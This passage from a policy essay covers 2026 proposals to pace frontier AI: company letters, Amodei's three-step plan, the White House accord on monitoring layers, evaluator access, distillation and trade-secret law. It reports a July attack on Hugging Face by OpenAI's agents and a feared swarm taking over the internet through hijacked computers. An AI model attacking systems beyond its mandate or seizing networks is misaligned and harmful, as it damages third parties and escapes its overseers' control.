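Whether China would accept verification is harder to judge, because it has done so in some treaties. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. That treaty applies the same rules to all its members and did not leave China with less than its rivals. But China has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs.

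AI looks more like the nuclear case while China is behind. Inspectors who counted China's chips would also learn how good its own designs are and how many American chips smugglers have brought in. If the higher estimates of smuggling are right, an honest declaration would invite new sanctions. China might still agree if the United States accepted the same inspections, promised not to punish past smuggling and relaxed its chip controls in return. Washington would then have to give up restrictions it can now impose on its own, and it had tightened them three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

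## What the leading AI companies have accepted

Companies do not join treaties, so if the United States accepted an international limit on AI training, Congress or a federal agency would have to turn it into binding rules for American developers. Developers can lobby for or against such rules, and they can make voluntary commitments while no rules exist. They also control the know-how that a sharing clause would cover, just as Moderna controlled the vaccine know-how it declined to teach the South African vaccine hub.

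During 2026 most of the leading American developers came to support some kind of limit, as long as their rivals faced it too. They have been much less willing to share how they train their best models.

### Asking for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

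Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. This committed them to little, because the letter asked only for the ability to slow down. OpenAI said in a statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that this point had arrived. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly controlled swarm might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he proposed three steps.

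1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei described parts of the second as "legally challenging", probably because of competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could count as doing so. But competitors may lobby together for a law that imposes the same delay on all of them. A company that wants a common limit therefore has a legal reason to ask the government to impose it.

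Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main fear, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

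Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* more carefully notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Some leading AI companies had already asked for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed on 15 September, suggesting that the industry did not need a common slowdown and citing Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

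Amodei supported limits, but not sharing technology with China. He wanted tighter restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against companies that train on American models' outputs without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times accused him of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Global Times ignored his reasons, but was right that China would get no technology under his plan.

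### One page at the White House

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary and one page long. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

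The companies accepted no limit on what they train, how fast they train it or when they release it. They promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but not to give one another any technology. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. A company could adopt all four layers without slowing down, which is presumably why Zuckerberg could sign two weeks after dissenting. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes him calling the accord "a significant positive step".

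Trump called the approach self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself. But the text says it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law later, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* also notes. If Congress did so, the companies would be legally bound to do what they had already accepted, but they would still face no limit on training.

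### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

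These changes make voluntary restraint less reliable, since companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race. They also explain why companies might accept a binding limit more readily than a voluntary one, because a law that covers every developer removes the fear of losing ground by stopping alone. DuPont reasoned similarly about CFCs when it asked for worldwide controls.

Both companies have nevertheless briefly slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Altman and Brockman say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that this came "at a real competitive cost". They complain that they must make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

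The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work fell short. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research runs continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

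The six-week delay is about a fifth of the seven-month lead over Chinese models that Epoch AI measured. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is probably much shorter, so the delay could weaken its position against OpenAI more than against China. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes.

### Who would set the limit

The two companies' November proposals differ most over who should decide. OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on capability thresholds and to prove their safeguards are good enough before crossing each one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would set the limits through federal legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Public agencies or licensed evaluators could block a model's training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede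 superar la IA a las personas*.

OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, or word fragments, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

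Comparing companies by perplexity is difficult because their models divide text differently. Suppose two models give the same overall probability to a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(100/120), or about 5.7, although it predicted the passage no better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

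OpenAI decided to publish its progress on this measure even though it considers the figures competitively sensitive. That is a small concession on sharing, because rivals learn how good OpenAI's models are without learning how it made them.

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. If a company produced such a model every six months and could do no other work on the successor while it waited, each cycle would take eight or nine months. In practice, its staff could keep working on the successor with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller.

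Neither proposal would stop AI development. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, but it does not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### What evaluators, customers, allies and rivals receive

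| Recipient | What leading American companies provide | What they usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Test access, and for a few, internal tools and documents | Some details of model design |
| Customers | Use of models online, including adapted versions | Weights and training methods of the best models |
| Allied governments | Early models for testing, services and help with data centres | Training methods |
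| Rivals | Published safety research and warnings about threats | Almost everything that would help them compete |

Evaluators get the most access. On 15 October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk staff. METR can publish its findings without permission, although Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publicly object to a deletion it thinks is unjustified, without revealing the content, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish.

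Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its safety information because some would help malicious users and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) adds that evaluators may also work for other companies, which is another reason to protect architecture. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that the laboratories have fallen short of full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to hide.

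Even the companies' most generous offer to outsiders excludes anything that might help a competitor. Companies would find it harder to give treaty inspectors access, because some of them could be Chinese officials. An organisation like METR could help by telling the American and Chinese governments only whether a company had kept to a limit, but the Chinese government would have to trust an evaluator that an American company had given access.

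Governments on good terms with the United States receive products and a chance to test them. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI safety institute, now called CAISI, examine models before release. Britain's institute has also tested their models. In 2025 OpenAI began offering foreign governments help with data centres and local versions of ChatGPT.

Rival AI companies exchange some safety information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 with some safeguards relaxed and published what they found. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies warn one another about threats and weaknesses. Each company gains if the others avoid a disaster that would bring the whole industry under suspicion, and sharing this information reveals little that would improve a rival's product.

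### Copying through the outputs

Selling access to a model also lets others train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, few enough that each could look like it belonged to a busy customer.

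OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Both companies' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but an American company can do little to enforce a contract against an anonymous customer in China. Copyright probably does not help either, since American law generally does not protect machine-written text with no human author. The companies therefore close accounts, limit who can buy access, and hide part of their models' reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

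The complaint is harder to accept because American developers trained their own models on vast amounts of text without the authors' permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But fraud and false identities are a separate wrong, and the scale of the copying matters to a company deciding whom to serve.

China could offer to stop distillation as part of a treaty, though it would first have to admit that the copying takes place. American companies would gain from Chinese action against fraudulent accounts, and Beijing could ask for lawful access to chips or models in return.

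### Giving models away

Leading companies sometimes share model weights voluntarily. OpenAI published two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since 2019. Meta's Llama 2 licence of 2023 let most businesses use the model free, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, so Meta could still refuse its largest competitors.

In July 2026 AI companies supported open models in a public letter that Anthropic did not sign. Three days later Anthropic published its own position, which the programmer Simon Willison summarises. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open weights, but warned that people could use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

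A company that releases weights voluntarily can wait until a model has lost most of its commercial value, and followers cannot count on receiving the next one. A treaty requiring companies to publish weights after a fixed delay would make releases predictable, but Anthropic's safety objection would apply to every model the treaty covered.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further on sharing than any other commitment by a leading developer. In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

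The clause has little practical force today. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close it is, and no rival has a clear right to enforce the promise. Someone who thinks Anthropic is careful and close to AGI could argue that OpenAI should already be helping it. OpenAI is instead competing hard, and wrote in its November statement that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally". It also wrote that no single company should emerge as the sole winner, which is hard to reconcile with joining the front-runner.

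The clause was also easier to write in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to protect. Investors have since put tens of billions of dollars into the company and would expect something in return if it gave its methods to a competitor.

### Fear of the technology or fear of rivals

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and should not decide how everyone else runs it. The timing of Amodei's essays also invites suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote the first and raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, 11 days before the second. A reputation for caution could attract customers and investors, and strict rules could burden smaller competitors.

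The form of a limit affects who gains from it. Suppose a leader scores 110 on some scale of capability, a follower scores 100, and both gain 15 points a year. A speed limit of five points a year would keep the leader ten points ahead indefinitely, whereas a ceiling of 115 would let the follower catch up within a year. Anthropic, which Karpf regards as ahead, has proposed a speed limit, while OpenAI has proposed ceilings that rise over time. Each company may simply favour the rule that suits it. But Amodei also wants companies to prove that their models are safer before crossing certain thresholds, so the contrast between the two companies is not complete.

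Other parts of Amodei's proposal are harder to explain by commercial advantage. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from regulating more strictly, and he does not want compliance with federal rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that cared only about profit would normally want both protections. Anthropic also delayed its training less than two weeks after its share sale, when investors had most reason to watch its growth. The delay might be good publicity, but it gave rivals time they could use.

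The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. It lost time by pausing in September. But in 2023 it lobbied to soften parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Brockman, who co-wrote the November statement, has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI laws. His donations are consistent with wanting one national rule instead of fifty different ones, so the test is whether he and OpenAI support a strict federal bill once Congress has one to vote on.

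The best evidence would come from a company supporting a rule that hurts it more than its rivals. Anthropic could back a limit that its own next model would exceed, or keep to a pause after losing its lead, though its February policy suggests that it would not stay paused without a law. Private lobbying would also be better evidence than essays, since a company that fears the technology should ask legislators for the same limits it requests in public.

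Fear of misuse and fear of competition are much harder to tell apart from a company's decisions about sharing, because either will lead it to refuse to publish the weights of its best models. The two motives should lead to different choices about safety methods, because a company that fears misuse would want every rival to use its methods, even if it had spent heavily to develop them.

### Forcing a company to disclose

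A treaty could oblige the United States to make its companies hand over weights or methods, but under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* the government might owe them compensation for taking their trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised confidentiality. It found no taking for later data, because Monsanto knew the agency might disclose them and chose to register its products anyway.

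Congress could therefore require sharing in future by making disclosure a condition of something companies want, such as a licence to train models above a certain size. The Supreme Court narrowed this route in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that the right to sell raisins was not a special government benefit that could be granted in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. Developers would argue that the right to train and sell software is not a special benefit either. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then have published. The government would have a stronger case if it offered something it did not have to provide, such as research money or computing power.

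Compensation could be very large. Courts usually award the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, but the methods behind a leading model have never been sold publicly. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling only part of its shares, more than 300 times the ozone fund's initial $240 million. That figure also reflects the value of its staff, customers and computers, not just its secrets, but Congress would still have to consider far larger payments than those it made under the Montreal Protocol.

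How much the companies would lose depends on how they share their technology. A trade secret keeps its legal protection while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so showing it to inspectors bound by confidentiality need not end that protection, but publishing it would. Giving it to a foreign competitor would destroy much of its value even if the public never saw it, and an American court could do little if the competitor broke a promise to keep it secret.

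Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profit and have some freedom to share technology voluntarily. The companies could license their technology to foreign partners or teach it to them under contract, unless export controls prevented it. So far they have mostly preferred to sell the finished service.

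Even a lawful order would transfer a model's weights more effectively than the methods used to train it. Weights are files that a company can copy in hours. A recipient could then run and adapt the model, but would still need to know how to choose the data, recover from failed runs and train a stronger successor. Some of that knowledge is written down, but the rest is known only to engineers, who can leave the company rather than teach its rivals.
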